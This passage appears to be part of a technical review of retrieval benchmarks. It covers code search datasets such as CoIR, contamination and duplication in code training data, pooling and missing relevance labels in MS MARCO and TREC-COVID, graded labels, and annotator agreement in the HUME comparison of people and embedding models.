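Li and colleagues also tried HumanEval and MBPP but left them out as too easy. Four small models all scored between 90 and 96 on both. HumanEval has few wrong answers to choose from, and solutions to exercises often have names that describe what they do. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) includes an MBPP example in which the task is to find the minimum number of squares that add up to a given number, and the solution is called `get_Min_Squares`.

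APPS is much harder. Its problem statements are long and often include a story, and its solutions may use meaningless names. One problem is about crafting torches in a computer game, and its solution is a few lines of arithmetic with a loop variable called `haaghfj`. The best model Li and colleagues tested scored 26.52 on APPS, and BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, scored 0.95.

### One accepted answer

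Suppose the query is "Add up the whole numbers from 1 to n". One function in the corpus uses a loop and another returns n(n + 1)/2. Both are correct, but only the loop has a relevance label, so the formula counts as wrong, just as an unlinked duplicate does in the forum tests.

The converted APPS has about one solution per problem, so a query has a second correct answer only when two problems are nearly the same. Second correct answers are more likely with docstring pairs. Among a million functions from GitHub, many read a JSON file or turn a date into text, but each counts as correct only for its own docstring. Li and colleagues list the single answer per query as a limitation of their benchmark.

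Benchmarks can identify several correct answers to a query by running the code. For *Beyond Retrieval*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) had two language models write solutions to contest problems in five programming languages, then ran all 3,414 programs against tests. Every solution that passed counts as relevant, and 68% of the queries that ask for code have at least two relevant solutions. *CoSQA+* (2024) also allows several functions per query. Software agents label the functions by writing and running tests, and their labels are 93.9% accurate when measured against the judgments of three Python experts.

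### What CoIR contains

CoIR combines ten datasets, eight of them existing ones. The last two columns give nDCG@10 scores from 2024, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Query and matching document | Origin | Corpus | BM25 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Problem, Python solution | Contest sites | 9,000 | 0.95 | 26.52 |
| CoSQA | Web search, Python function | Search logs, GitHub | 21,000 | 13.96 | 32.76 |
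| Synthetic Text2SQL | Question, database query | Machine-generated | 106,000 | 16.92 | 69.26 |
| CodeSearchNet | Function, its docstring | GitHub | 1 million | 26.75 | 81.79 |
| CodeSearchNet-CCR | Start of a function, the rest of it | GitHub | 1 million | 34.69 | 73.45 |
| CodeTransOcean-DL | Program, same program for another deep-learning library | Code translation dataset | 816 | 8.69 | 33.24 |
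| CodeTransOcean-Contest | Python program, C++ equivalent | Rosetta Code | 1,000 | 50.13 | 82.55 |
| StackOverflow QA | Question, top-voted answer | Stack Overflow | 20,000 | 56.80 | 91.54 |
| CodeFeedback-ST | Instruction, reply | Language models | 156,000 | 54.32 | 74.52 |
| CodeFeedback-MT | Dialogue, final reply | Language models | 66,000 | 34.73 | 41.99 |

Voyage-Code-002, a commercial model for code, had the highest average score on CoIR, 56.26, just ahead of the general-purpose E5-Mistral at 55.18. No model led on every dataset. Performance on ordinary text only partly predicted performance on code. Among seven models that Li and colleagues also compared on BEIR, GTE-Base ranked second on BEIR and sixth on CoIR.

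Most models scored far better on CodeSearchNet than on CoIR as a whole, with OpenAI's Ada-002 scoring 28.6 points higher. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a dataset that had been public for years. The dataset might simply be easier, although BM25 scored slightly below its CoIR average on it. Another possible explanation is that the queries contain the answers. In a sample in their paper, the function used as the query still includes its docstring, which matches the text to be found almost word for word. If every function looked like that, BM25 should have scored much higher than 26.75, so the sample may not be typical.

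Truncating long inputs also distorted some scores. Li and colleagues cut texts after 512 tokens (words or parts of words), but the multi-turn dialogues average over 4,000 words. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased GTE-Base's score on these dialogues from 28.48 to 51.32.

Xue and colleagues have since reviewed the ten datasets and found faults in all of them. CodeSearchNet-CCR cuts functions at a random character, sometimes in the middle of a word, so the task is closer to completing a string than to searching. In the multi-turn set, the dialogue often contains a full solution.

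Even the human-labelled set has problems. For *CoSQA*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) had at least three people annotate each of 20,604 query-function pairs. Xue and colleagues checked 80 test pairs and judged only about 40% reasonable. In one mismatch, a search for how to check that a file is read-only is paired with a function that checks whether a file can be read.

### Benchmarks and scores in 2026

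Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble more closely how programmers and coding agents search. The first level of CORE-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps older datasets such as APPS and CodeSearchNet. In the second, the query is a bug report or change request, the corpus is the repository as it stood before the change, and the relevant documents are the pieces of code that developers then edited. The third adds tests, documentation and other code that language models selected as helpful for the change. The scores are nDCG@10.

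| Model | Older code search | Code to edit | Wider context |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral | 54.7 | 18.3 | 33.9 |
| Jina-code-embeddings-1.5b | 56.2 | 17.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 72.7 | 18.3 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 71.7 | 20.3 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, trained further on code changes | 63.0 | 32.8 | 50.2 |

The Qwen3 models score much higher than E5-Mistral on older code search datasets, but have almost no lead when searching within repositories. Further training on code changes from other sources improved search within repositories but lowered scores on the older datasets by 8.7 points. The edit labels have a milder form of the single-answer problem, since developers could often have fixed the same bug elsewhere in the code.

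On CoREB, the benchmark from *Beyond Retrieval*, Gemini Embedding 2 has the best overall score, 0.637. Jina-code-embeddings-1.5b scores 0.603 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 0.481, the reverse of their order on CORE-Bench's older datasets. The gap between these two is widest when the query is a program and the model has to find its equivalent in another programming language (0.671 against 0.320).

All eleven models scored close to zero on CoREB's short search queries. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the queries giving too little context. But one of their examples describes an unusual string puzzle quite precisely, so faulty labels are another possible cause.

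*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the retrieved material helps a language model write correct programs. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) uses contest solutions to test whether embeddings place equivalent programs in different languages close together, and whether they do the same for programs by the same author. FreshStack and the private code sets of RTEB, a newer retrieval benchmark, are meant to test models on material they are unlikely to have trained on.

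### Copied code and random splits

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, searched ten code datasets for near-duplicates, files or functions with mostly the same names and constants. The datasets' creators had already removed exact copies, yet between 4.7% and 68.7% of the items were redundant. An earlier study of GitHub as a whole, by Lopes and colleagues, found even more duplication.

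Copies are a problem because a random split separates them. Suppose an item exists in k copies and a share p of the dataset goes into the training split. The chance that a copy in the test split has at least one twin in the training split is

1 − (1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a random split puts 80% of the data in the training set, a test item that appears twice in the dataset has an 80% chance of having its other copy in the training data. For an item that appears three times, the chance that at least one other copy is there is 96%. Allamanis calculated that with 60% of the data in the training set, 5.7% to 77.8% of test items would have a copy in the training data, depending on the dataset.

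To measure the effect, Allamanis trained a simple code-completion model on JavaScript files. It predicted the next token correctly 55.1% of the time on a test set that included copies of training files and 49.1% of the time on one without them. Its accuracy on variable and function names fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. Larger versions of the model gained more from the copies, so duplication can also distort comparisons between models.

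In one large Java dataset, assigning whole projects to one split or the other reduced the share of test files with a copy in the training data from 24.1% to 8.9%. Husain and colleagues instead removed near-duplicates from CodeSearchNet, partly with Allamanis's method. But Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karaman and Akarsu that still found 15–25% near-duplication between test and training splits in data of the same type. Copies can also occur across datasets. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) examines overlap between CodeSearchNet, used as pretraining data, and five other code datasets.

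Duplicates within a retrieval corpus add noise to the scores even if no model has trained on them. A model gives identical functions identical embeddings, so the labelled copy ranks first or second by chance.

### Exercises in public training data

Solutions to popular exercises circulate widely on GitHub and enter training corpora from there. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced a 3-terabyte collection of openly licensed code, reports exact copies of HumanEval problem texts in all the Python subsets used for training. MBPP texts appeared only in the subsets that included code under any licence.

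Riddell and colleagues looked for the solutions, both in The Stack and in the code portion of The Pile, a general text collection. They compared the characters and also the structure of the programs, so that renamed variables would not hide a match. These shares of the solutions had a perfect match:

| Exercise set | The Pile | The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

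Riddell and colleagues found these matches even though The Stack's makers had tried to filter out both exercise sets. Some matches may be coincidental, because there are only so many ways to write a three-line function. But the search covered only part of The Stack, so the true shares could be higher. It did not include APPS or DS-1000, though Xue and colleagues cite other work with evidence of contamination in APPS. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) extends the search to 83 software engineering benchmarks, using the training data of the code model StarCoder, and provides versions without the leaked items.

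These studies concern models that write code. An embedding model built on one of them inherits what it learned in pretraining, but seeing a solution in pretraining probably helps less than contrastive training on problems paired with their solutions. CoIR's training splits contain such pairs, and developers train on them. Xue and colleagues themselves trained a reranker, a model that re-sorts search results, on CodeSearchNet, APPS, CoSQA and CodeFeedback.

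They also tested for memorisation by changing the names, story and examples in contest problems while keeping the underlying task. On problems from September 2024 to January 2025, the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved fell from 34.7% to 22.4%. On problems from the following months, after the official cutoff for its reliable knowledge, the share rose slightly, from 28.5% to 30.3%. Memorising some of the older problems would produce this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, which has the same official cutoff, did worse on the rewritten problems from both periods. Either its training data included some of the later problems, or the rewriting itself made them harder for it.

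## What do human relevance labels capture, and what do they miss?

The labels in forum, news and code tests mostly come from existing structure. For other retrieval tests, people read documents and decide which ones answer a query. Annotators can recognise a good answer that has no link to the question and shares no words with it. But reading takes time, so they see only a tiny part of the corpus.

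### Choosing what to judge

TREC-COVID, a test of search in coronavirus research, has 50 topics and 191,175 articles, which makes about 9.6 million topic-article pairs. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) assumes that one person can judge 50 articles an hour. At that rate, judging every pair would take about 96 years of full-time work.

Organisers therefore use pooling, which became standard through TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in the United States. It works like this:

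1. Several search systems rank the corpus for each query.
2. The organisers merge the top λ documents from each system into one pool and drop repeats.
3. Annotators judge every document in the pool.
4. Scoring counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

Suppose the pool depth λ is 2, and the top two documents from three systems are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 4. The pool then has four documents. If all three systems rank document 5 third, nobody judges it.

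The method relies on most relevant documents being near the top of at least one system's list. This is more plausible with large pools. For TREC-8, a 1999 collection of news and government documents, the organisers took the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of results. The sets overlapped a lot, so assessors judged about 1,740 documents per topic instead of 7,100.

### Three designs

| | MS MARCO passages | TREC-COVID | MIRACL |
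|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Searches typed into Bing | 50 topics by the organisers | Questions by native speakers of 18 languages |
| Corpus | 8.8 million web passages | 191,175 research articles | Wikipedia passages in each language |
| Judges | Crowd workers | People with biomedical training | Native speakers |
| Documents seen per query | About 10 | 1,386 on average | 10 |
| Labels | Usually one passage marked as containing an answer | Relevant, partially relevant, not relevant | Relevant, not relevant |

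MS MARCO began as a reading comprehension dataset. Its makers took searches from Bing's logs, mostly ones phrased as questions, and had software extract ten passages from the pages Bing returned. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) points out that annotators saw the ten passages together and marked one that contained an answer. Apparently nobody asked them to mark every such passage or pick the best one. Of the 6,980 queries in the development split, 94% have a single labelled passage and none has more than four. Machine-translated versions of MS MARCO use the same labels.

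TREC-COVID has far fewer queries and far more judgments for each. It ran in five rounds in 2020, with 556 submissions from 92 teams. The pools in each round were shallow, with a depth of only 7 in the first, but the judgments added up to 69,318. The judges included medical students and specialists who index papers for the US National Library of Medicine. Some topics may still have needed more judgments. For the topic on cytokine storms, an immune reaction, 77.3% of the judged articles were at least partially relevant, compared with 7.9% for hand sanitiser. The high share for cytokine storms suggests that more relevant articles lay outside the pool.

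In MIRACL, annotators write a question after reading the first 100 words of a random Wikipedia article. They then judge the ten passages with the highest average score across three search models, as *Making a MIRACL* (2022) explains. *MessIRve* (2024), which introduced a Spanish retrieval dataset, lists MIRACL's explicit "not relevant" labels as one of its advantages. MS MARCO has no such labels, so its users cannot tell a passage that an annotator rejected from one that nobody read.

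These designs suit different purposes. A few unusually easy or hard queries have little effect on an average over thousands, but they can shift an average over 50 topics. When each query has only one label, though, the score depends heavily on which passage got it.

### What a missing label does to a score

Suppose three passages answer a query but only one is labelled as relevant. A model ranks the two unlabelled passages first and the labelled one third. With the single label, its nDCG@10 is 0.5. With complete labels, its DCG@10 is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, the highest possible value, so its nDCG@10 is 1.

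A second model ranks the labelled passage first, followed by nine irrelevant ones. It scores 1 with the single label and 1/2.13 = 0.47 with complete labels. The worse model therefore scores higher when labels are missing.

*A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection* (Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat, 2021) gives a real case like the first model's. For the query "how long is super bowl game", keyword search returned three passages that all say the event takes about four hours, but only the third has a relevance label.

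A label can also be wrong. For the query "idaho definition of signed", the passage labelled relevant is about penalties under Idaho's real estate law and does not define the word.

### How many relevant passages have no label?

The largest recent count is in *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026). It covers 3,657 queries from MS MARCO, Natural Questions (questions typed into Google) and five parts of the RobustQA benchmark. The researchers pooled the top ten passages from 25 search systems. Language models filtered and judged the passages, and crowd workers decided the 4,056 cases on which the models disagreed. A passage counted as relevant if it supported one of the recorded answers.

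The original datasets had 6,976 passages labelled relevant for these queries. Ban and colleagues found another 29,824, more than four times as many. MS MARCO had the most gaps, with relevant but unlabelled passages making up 36.2% of a system's top ten results on average, compared with 16.3% for Natural Questions and 7.9% for RobustQA's recreation questions. With the new labels included, the share of MS MARCO queries for which a system had at least one relevant passage in its top ten rose from 51% to 82%.

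Human annotators found similar gaps in *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a Chinese dataset from web search. They checked the best five passages from a pool of five systems and found at least one missed relevant passage for 71.53% of queries. The average number of relevant passages per query rose from 2.43 to 4.91.

More complete labels can raise or lower scores. In Ban and colleagues' data, nDCG@10 rose on MS MARCO but fell for most systems on the other datasets. With the added labels, queries had about ten relevant passages on average, so the best possible ranking had a much higher DCG. A system that could once get a perfect score by ranking one relevant passage first now had to fill its top ten with relevant passages. Scores from before and after such a revision are therefore not comparable.

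### Does the order of the models change?

Missing labels affect a comparison between models only if they lower some scores more than others. Ban and colleagues ranked the 25 systems by how often each had a relevant passage in its top ten results, and 20 of them changed rank when the missing labels were added. But many of the systems had similar scores, and the best one, an embedding model called Arctic, stayed first.

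Arabzadeh and colleagues studied the top of MS MARCO's leaderboard, starting with a neural search system that ranked a passage other than the labelled one first for 5,112 queries. Crowd workers compared the two passages side by side and preferred the system's choice 58.6% of the time. For the query "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about careers, but the workers preferred one about an instruction in industrial programming. Both readings of the query are reasonable. The workers' choices were noisy, but random errors would pull the result towards 50%.

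For 500 queries, the researchers then had workers compare the top passages from leading systems with each other and with the labelled passage. The winner became the new label. The system that had ranked first of 16 under the original labels fell to seventh. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.65 between the old and new rankings, so about one pair of systems in six swapped order. A hypothetical system that always ranked the originally labelled passage first would have scored below 12 of the 16 under the new labels. However, the new labels favour the leading systems, since most of the candidate passages came from their results.

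Mackenzie and colleagues found more reassuring results when they ranked 75 systems on MS MARCO, then treated up to 20 further passages per query as relevant. Scores changed a lot, but the rankings remained similar, with a version of τ that gives the top ranks more weight staying above 0.9. However, they chose the extra passages for their similarity to the labelled one. A system that finds the labelled passage will tend to find similar ones too, so this method cannot show whether rankings would change if the missed answers looked different.

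These results are compatible. In Arabzadeh and colleagues' data, the two weakest systems came last with either set of labels, and the big changes in rank were among the top systems. MS MARCO's single labels can separate a good system from a poor one, but they are weak evidence about which of several good systems is best.

### Pool bias

Missing labels do the most harm to systems that work differently from those used to choose documents for labeling. If keyword search chose the candidates, annotators never see a relevant document that uses other words, and an embedding model that finds it gets no credit. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in many of the benchmark's datasets. For example, seven of the eight methods used to find candidates in a collection of tweets relied on matching words.

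They measured the effect on TREC-COVID, whose pool of documents to judge came from many different systems. For each system they tested, they looked for unjudged documents in its top ten results. They then judged 980 query-document pairs themselves, without knowing which system had found each document.

| System | Method | Unjudged in top ten | nDCG@10, original labels | nDCG@10, added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
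| BM25 + CE | Keyword search, then reranking | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| docT5query | Keyword search with generated queries added to documents | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| BM25 | Keyword search | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ColBERT | An embedding for each token | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| ANCE | One embedding per text | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| DPR | One embedding per text | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| TAS-B | One embedding per text | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |

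ANCE went from just behind BM25 to well ahead of it. DPR and TAS-B gained about as much but stayed behind BM25, so missing labels explain only part of their low scores.

The same thing can happen between generations of neural models. *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested a reranker that writes out its reasoning before it judges a passage. The test used TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has deep judgments for 43 queries on MS MARCO passages. Of the passages in each model's top tens, 96.1% had judgments for RankLLaMA 7B, an older reranker, compared with 83.5% for Rank1-7B. When the researchers judged Rank1-7B's 71 unjudged passages, they found 61 of them relevant. Its score rose from 66.1 to 78.6, while RankLLaMA 7B's rose from 76.2 to 76.9, which put Rank1-7B ahead.

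The researchers were judging their own model's results. They rechecked only passages that had counted against a model, so mistakes in a model's favour stayed in the data. Still, a gap this large in judged passages is a good reason to distrust the original order.

Deep pools seem more reliable. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) re-examined TREC-8 using three neural systems, two keyword systems and 52 old submissions that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found 158 relevant. Adding these judgments barely changed the ranking of 134 sets of results (τ above 0.99).

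TREC-8's pool was deep, and some of its submissions came from manual searches. The neural systems were also fairly weak on this collection, with one ranking 96th, so the result may not extend to today's models. More judging can matter a great deal when the pool is shallow. *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* (2020) reports that one of the team's first-round submissions rose 35 places after deeper judging.

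Readers can check for pool bias by looking at what share of each system's top ten documents have a judgment. The comparison between systems is probably fair if the shares are similar, but if they differ widely, a small lead is weak evidence that one system is better. This check requires explicit "not relevant" labels, so it does not work on MS MARCO's own labels.

### The same gaps in training data

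Missing labels affect training too. In the contrastive stage, developers often use highly ranked unlabeled passages as the non-matching texts, because they are harder to tell apart from the right answer than random ones. When Weller and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 judge such passages from MS MARCO, it rated roughly 80% of them relevant. A model trained with relevant passages as non-matches learns to push correct answers away from the query. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes how to use language models to find these mislabeled passages and remove or relabel them.

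The training and development splits of MS MARCO also come from the same annotation process. A model trained on the training split can learn which of several correct passages an annotator was likely to mark, which raises its score on the development split without making it better at search. Arabzadeh and colleagues quote MS MARCO's own organisers on this risk.

Labelled passages have a recognisable style. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) compared them with unjudged passages in four datasets and found that the labelled ones were mostly self-contained summaries of well-known subjects, while the unjudged ones were often about niche subjects or had pronouns that made no sense out of context. Clear introductions answer more questions, so this difference partly reflects real relevance. But a model could also raise its score by ranking encyclopedia-style openings highly whatever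 the query.

### MMTEB's reduced corpora

Enevoldsen and colleagues used a form of pooling to cut MMTEB's large retrieval corpora to 250 documents per query. They chose the documents by combining results from BM25, multilingual-e5-large and the much larger E5-Mistral. Nobody judged these documents for relevance. The existing relevance labels stayed the same, and the pool only determined which other documents remained to be ranked against the labeled ones.

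Pool bias has the opposite effect here, and models that differ most from the three systems stand to gain the most. As long as the labelled documents stay in the corpus, removing others can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. For example, a very different model might rank an irrelevant document first and the labelled one second, scoring 0.63 on the full corpus. If none of the three systems ranked the irrelevant document highly, it is no longer in the corpus, and the model scores 1. The E5 models gain little from this, because the irrelevant documents they rank highly are mostly still there.

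The evidence suggests that the effect on rankings is small. Besides their initial tests on the retrieval corpora, Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the English benchmark's model rankings before and after they reduced its datasets, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.97. That figure covers all task types, including clustering, so it is not a direct test of the retrieval corpora. In *HAKARI-Bench*, Tateno (2026) made small versions of retrieval datasets and got a correlation of 0.973 with the full English BEIR.

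Even with correlations this high, the top models can change order. If first swaps with second, third with fourth, and so on through a ranking of 20 models, the Spearman correlation is still 0.985. The reduced corpora are good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but a model with a narrow lead may not keep it on the full corpus, especially if it works differently from the three used to build the pool.

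### Real searches and questions written from a text

In retrieval tests that reuse question-answering data, some questions come from people who wanted an answer, and others come from annotators who could see the text and reused its words.

An annotator shown the invented passage "An underactive thyroid often causes fatigue and sensitivity to cold" might write "What does an underactive thyroid often cause?", which keyword search can match easily. Someone with the condition might type "why am i always tired and freezing", which shares only the word "and" with the passage.

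Thakur and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On Natural Questions, ANCE scored 0.446 and BM25 0.329. On FEVER, whose queries are claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia articles, BM25 scored 0.753 and ANCE 0.669. Besides the wording of the queries, ANCE's training on MS MARCO's searches may also have contributed to the difference, because those searches resemble Natural Questions more than they resemble claims.

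MIRACL lies between these two kinds. Its annotators wrote their questions after reading the beginning of an article but before seeing any search results, so they could not copy from the passages they would later judge unless the article's opening was among them. But they wrote questions as a job, and someone who needs an answer may ask about other things.

MS MARCO's queries come from real searches, but its retrieval version leaves out every query for which annotators found no answer in Bing's ten passages. According to *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022), this removed 38% of the training queries and 45% of the development queries. Some of these queries may have had no answer on the web, but others were presumably just hard for Bing. The test therefore contains too few of the queries on which a better model could show an advantage.

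Reuse can also change what a dataset tests. Weller and colleagues describe two cases in BEIR. FiQA uses the titles of finance forum posts as queries but leaves out the body of the posts, where people often explained what they meant. SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. Its makers marked some claims as having too little evidence to support or refute them, but the retrieval version kept those claims as queries, so a model gets credit for finding abstracts that don't settle them.

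### Binary and graded labels

A binary label treats a passage that fully answers the query like one that barely does. TREC's Deep Learning track uses four grades instead, which *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) defines as follows:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is about the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2, highly relevant: it has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material.
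- 1, related: it seems connected to the query but does not answer it.
- 0, irrelevant: it has nothing to do with the query.

nDCG can use the grades directly in place of 0 and 1. Suppose a query has one passage with grade 3 and one with grade 2. A model that ranks them in this order gets 3 + 2 × 0.63 = 4.26, the best possible value, so its score is 1. With the order reversed, it gets 2 + 3 × 0.63 = 3.89, or a score of 0.91. If both labels were simply "relevant", each order would score 1, and the benchmark could not reward the better one.

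Graded labels also require a decision about how much credit to give for partial relevance. If the grades are used directly as scores, a related passage that doesn't contain an answer gets a third of the credit of a perfect one. For metrics that need binary labels, the track counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant and the others as irrelevant. TREC-COVID's middle label, "partially relevant", instead means that an article answers part of the question.

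Detailed grading takes effort, so few queries get it. *Collective Relevance Labeling for Passage Retrieval* (2022) evaluates models on the same passage collection using both MS MARCO's binary labels for 6,980 queries and the track's graded labels for 43 queries from 2019 and 54 from 2020. A model's lead is more convincing if it appears on both sets, because they have different weaknesses. Chance affects scores less on the larger set, but the smaller set leaves fewer relevant passages unlabeled, and its grades distinguish full answers from partial ones.

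## Do people agree with the labels, and can language models replace them?

Benchmark scores are calculated as if every recorded label were correct, but a second annotator might have chosen a different one. If people often disagree about the right label, a high score may only mean that a model has learned one group of annotators' habits. Researchers check for this by having several people label the same items. Language models now do some of the labelling, and their labels need the same check.

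### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators agree. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who label at random will then often agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

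Suppose two annotators judge 100 passages and each marks 20 as relevant. They agree on 10 relevant passages and 70 irrelevant ones, so observed agreement is 0.80. If both had labeled at random at these rates, they would agree on "relevant" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and on "irrelevant" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each annotator had marked half the passages as relevant, the same observed agreement would give a κ of 0.6. κ values from datasets with very different label frequencies are therefore hard to compare.

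Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For clustering, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often two annotators agree, across all pairs of items, on whether a pair belongs in the same cluster, and corrects for chance. For ratings and rankings, researchers usually report Spearman correlation (ρ).

### People and embedding models on the same items

MTEB compares models with each other but doesn't measure how well people do the same tasks. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) had people do tasks from the benchmark. They took 16 MTEB datasets, which make 26 tasks when each language is counted separately, and drew 20 to 50 items for each. The languages were English, Arabic, Russian, Danish and Norwegian. They also ran 13 embedding models on the same items.

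People averaged 77.6, behind three of the models. The best, jasper_en_vision_language_v1, averaged 80.1. People beat the median model on 16 of the 26 tasks but beat the best model on only four: sentiment in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian, and the similarity of Arabic news articles.

Two people did each English task, so these have agreement figures:

| English task | Agreement | People | Best model |
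|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in short posts | κ 0.39 | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Sentiment | κ 0.24 | 77.5 | 95.5 |
| Toxic comments | κ 0.55 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Tweet sentiment | κ 0.41 | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Clustering arXiv papers | ARI 0.00 | 49.2 | 84.6 |
| Clustering Reddit posts | ARI 0.42 | 68.8 | 100.0 |
| Clustering sentences by topic (SIB-200) | ARI 0.15 | 54.0 | 83.3 |
| Clustering texts about cities | ARI 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
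| Reranking, Core17 | ρ 0.80 | 85.2 | 98.8 |
| Reranking, News21 | ρ 0.85 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Reranking, Robust04 | ρ 0.75 | 88.5 | 98.8 |
| Reranking, Wikipedia | ρ 0.64 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Similarity, SICK-R | ρ 0.63 | 82.7 | 94.1 |
| Similarity, STS12 | ρ 0.77 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Similarity, STS22 | ρ 0.75 | 78.4 | 82.9 |
| Similarity, STSBenchmark | ρ 0.58 | 80.4 | 90.9 |

The paper's text reports a best emotion score of 87.1, but its result tables show 75.4. The 87.1 is the same model's average over the four English classification tasks.

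The emotion task has six labels, and the two annotators chose the same label for 52.1% of the posts. Some posts, such as "i feel all funny sometimes", could fit almost any label. Others seem mislabeled, such as a post labeled "joy" whose writer feels "very cheated" about supporting the family while someone else plays video games.

The two annotators agreed about arXiv papers, whose labels come from overlapping subject categories, no more often than expected by chance. But in reranking, people mostly agreed on which documents answer a query.

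### Do the models win by copying labelling habits?

El Assadi and colleagues infer that where people disagree, models beat them by reproducing consistent patterns in the labels, not by understanding the text better. Their main evidence is that models lead by the most on tasks with low agreement. The table roughly supports this, since the four largest gaps, all between 29 and 36 points, are on tasks with agreement below 0.45. The reranking results fit less well, because the best model beat people on all six tasks even though agreement was high.

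The same pattern would appear if the annotators made mistakes. Random mistakes lower both their agreement and their score, which widens the gap even if every recorded label is right. Telling the two explanations apart requires another annotator that has only the text and the instructions. The researchers therefore gave the classification, reranking and similarity tasks to nine language models, with the same instructions the human annotators had.

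English sentiment had the lowest human agreement of the classification tasks, but the nine language models scored between 93 and 100 on it, and two matched all 40 recorded labels. These labels evidently follow from the text, so the low human score reflects the annotators more than the dataset. Some of the models may have seen the data in training, but memorization alone is unlikely to explain such high scores from nine models by four developers.

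On Emotion, by contrast, the language models scored between 29.2 and 43.1, all below the human 45.8. The text and instructions were apparently not enough to recover the recorded labels, so the best embedding models must have got information elsewhere. One source is the labelled examples that MTEB uses to train a classifier, which the annotators didn't see. But all 13 embedding models had this help, and seven still scored below people.

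The two best models, jasper at 75.4 and stella at 71.9, come from the same research team, and the next best scored only 56.2. Shared training data would explain their lead. If that data included the emotion dataset's training split, the models could have learned its labelling habits directly. That would be consistent with the researchers' inference, because it would explain how the models picked up those habits. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models were trained on that split.

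The arXiv result may have other explanations. For example, the annotators chose how many groups to make, whereas MTEB's software sets that number for the clustering algorithm. Two annotators can both group the texts sensibly and still have low agreement if one makes four broad groups and the other makes twelve narrow ones.

V-measure is also unreliable with only 30 items. If the papers came from ten categories of three papers each, an annotator who put every paper in its own group would get a V-measure of 81. The study's two annotators got very different scores, 35.3 and 63.2. The near-zero agreement shows that "group these papers" has no single right answer. The gap between 49.2 and 84.6 is little evidence of who understands the papers better.

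Missing guidelines may explain some of the other gaps. The original instructions for many MTEB datasets are not public, so El Assadi and colleagues wrote their own from the descriptions in the dataset papers. In the Russian part of STS22, the recorded scores mark some pairs as identical even though one text has much more detail than the other. The new annotator rated such pairs as only partly similar. Both ratings could be right if the original annotators were told to ignore extra detail.

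### Limits of the human scores

Only three people did the annotation, two on most English tasks and one on each non-English task. All three were co-authors of the paper, men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology. They had no special training for the tasks, and El Assadi and colleagues expect experts to score higher, especially on technical material. A larger and more varied group might also disagree more about what counts as toxic or sad.

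The human scores are not always simple averages either. On tweet sentiment, the two annotators agreed on 28 of 45 tweets. At least one of them must have been wrong on each of the other 17, so their average accuracy could be at most 81.1%, yet the reported score is 84.4.

The samples are also small. On the 30 Arabic news pairs, one person scored 67.5 and the best model scored 40.9. The researchers call the difference significant because 40.9 lies just outside the person's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 41.7 to 83.3. But the model's score comes from the same 30 pairs and is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 6 to 67. If the two scores came from independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The best model was built for English yet beat three multilingual E5 models, which also suggests that the sample is too small.

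The human lead on Arabic sentiment, 95.0 against 77.5, is more convincing, though it also depends on one annotator. El Assadi and colleagues attribute such leads to cultural and linguistic knowledge that models lack. But the nine language models scored between 85.5 and 95.0 on the same texts, so the weakness may lie in the embedding models, or in how the test uses them, rather than in language models generally.

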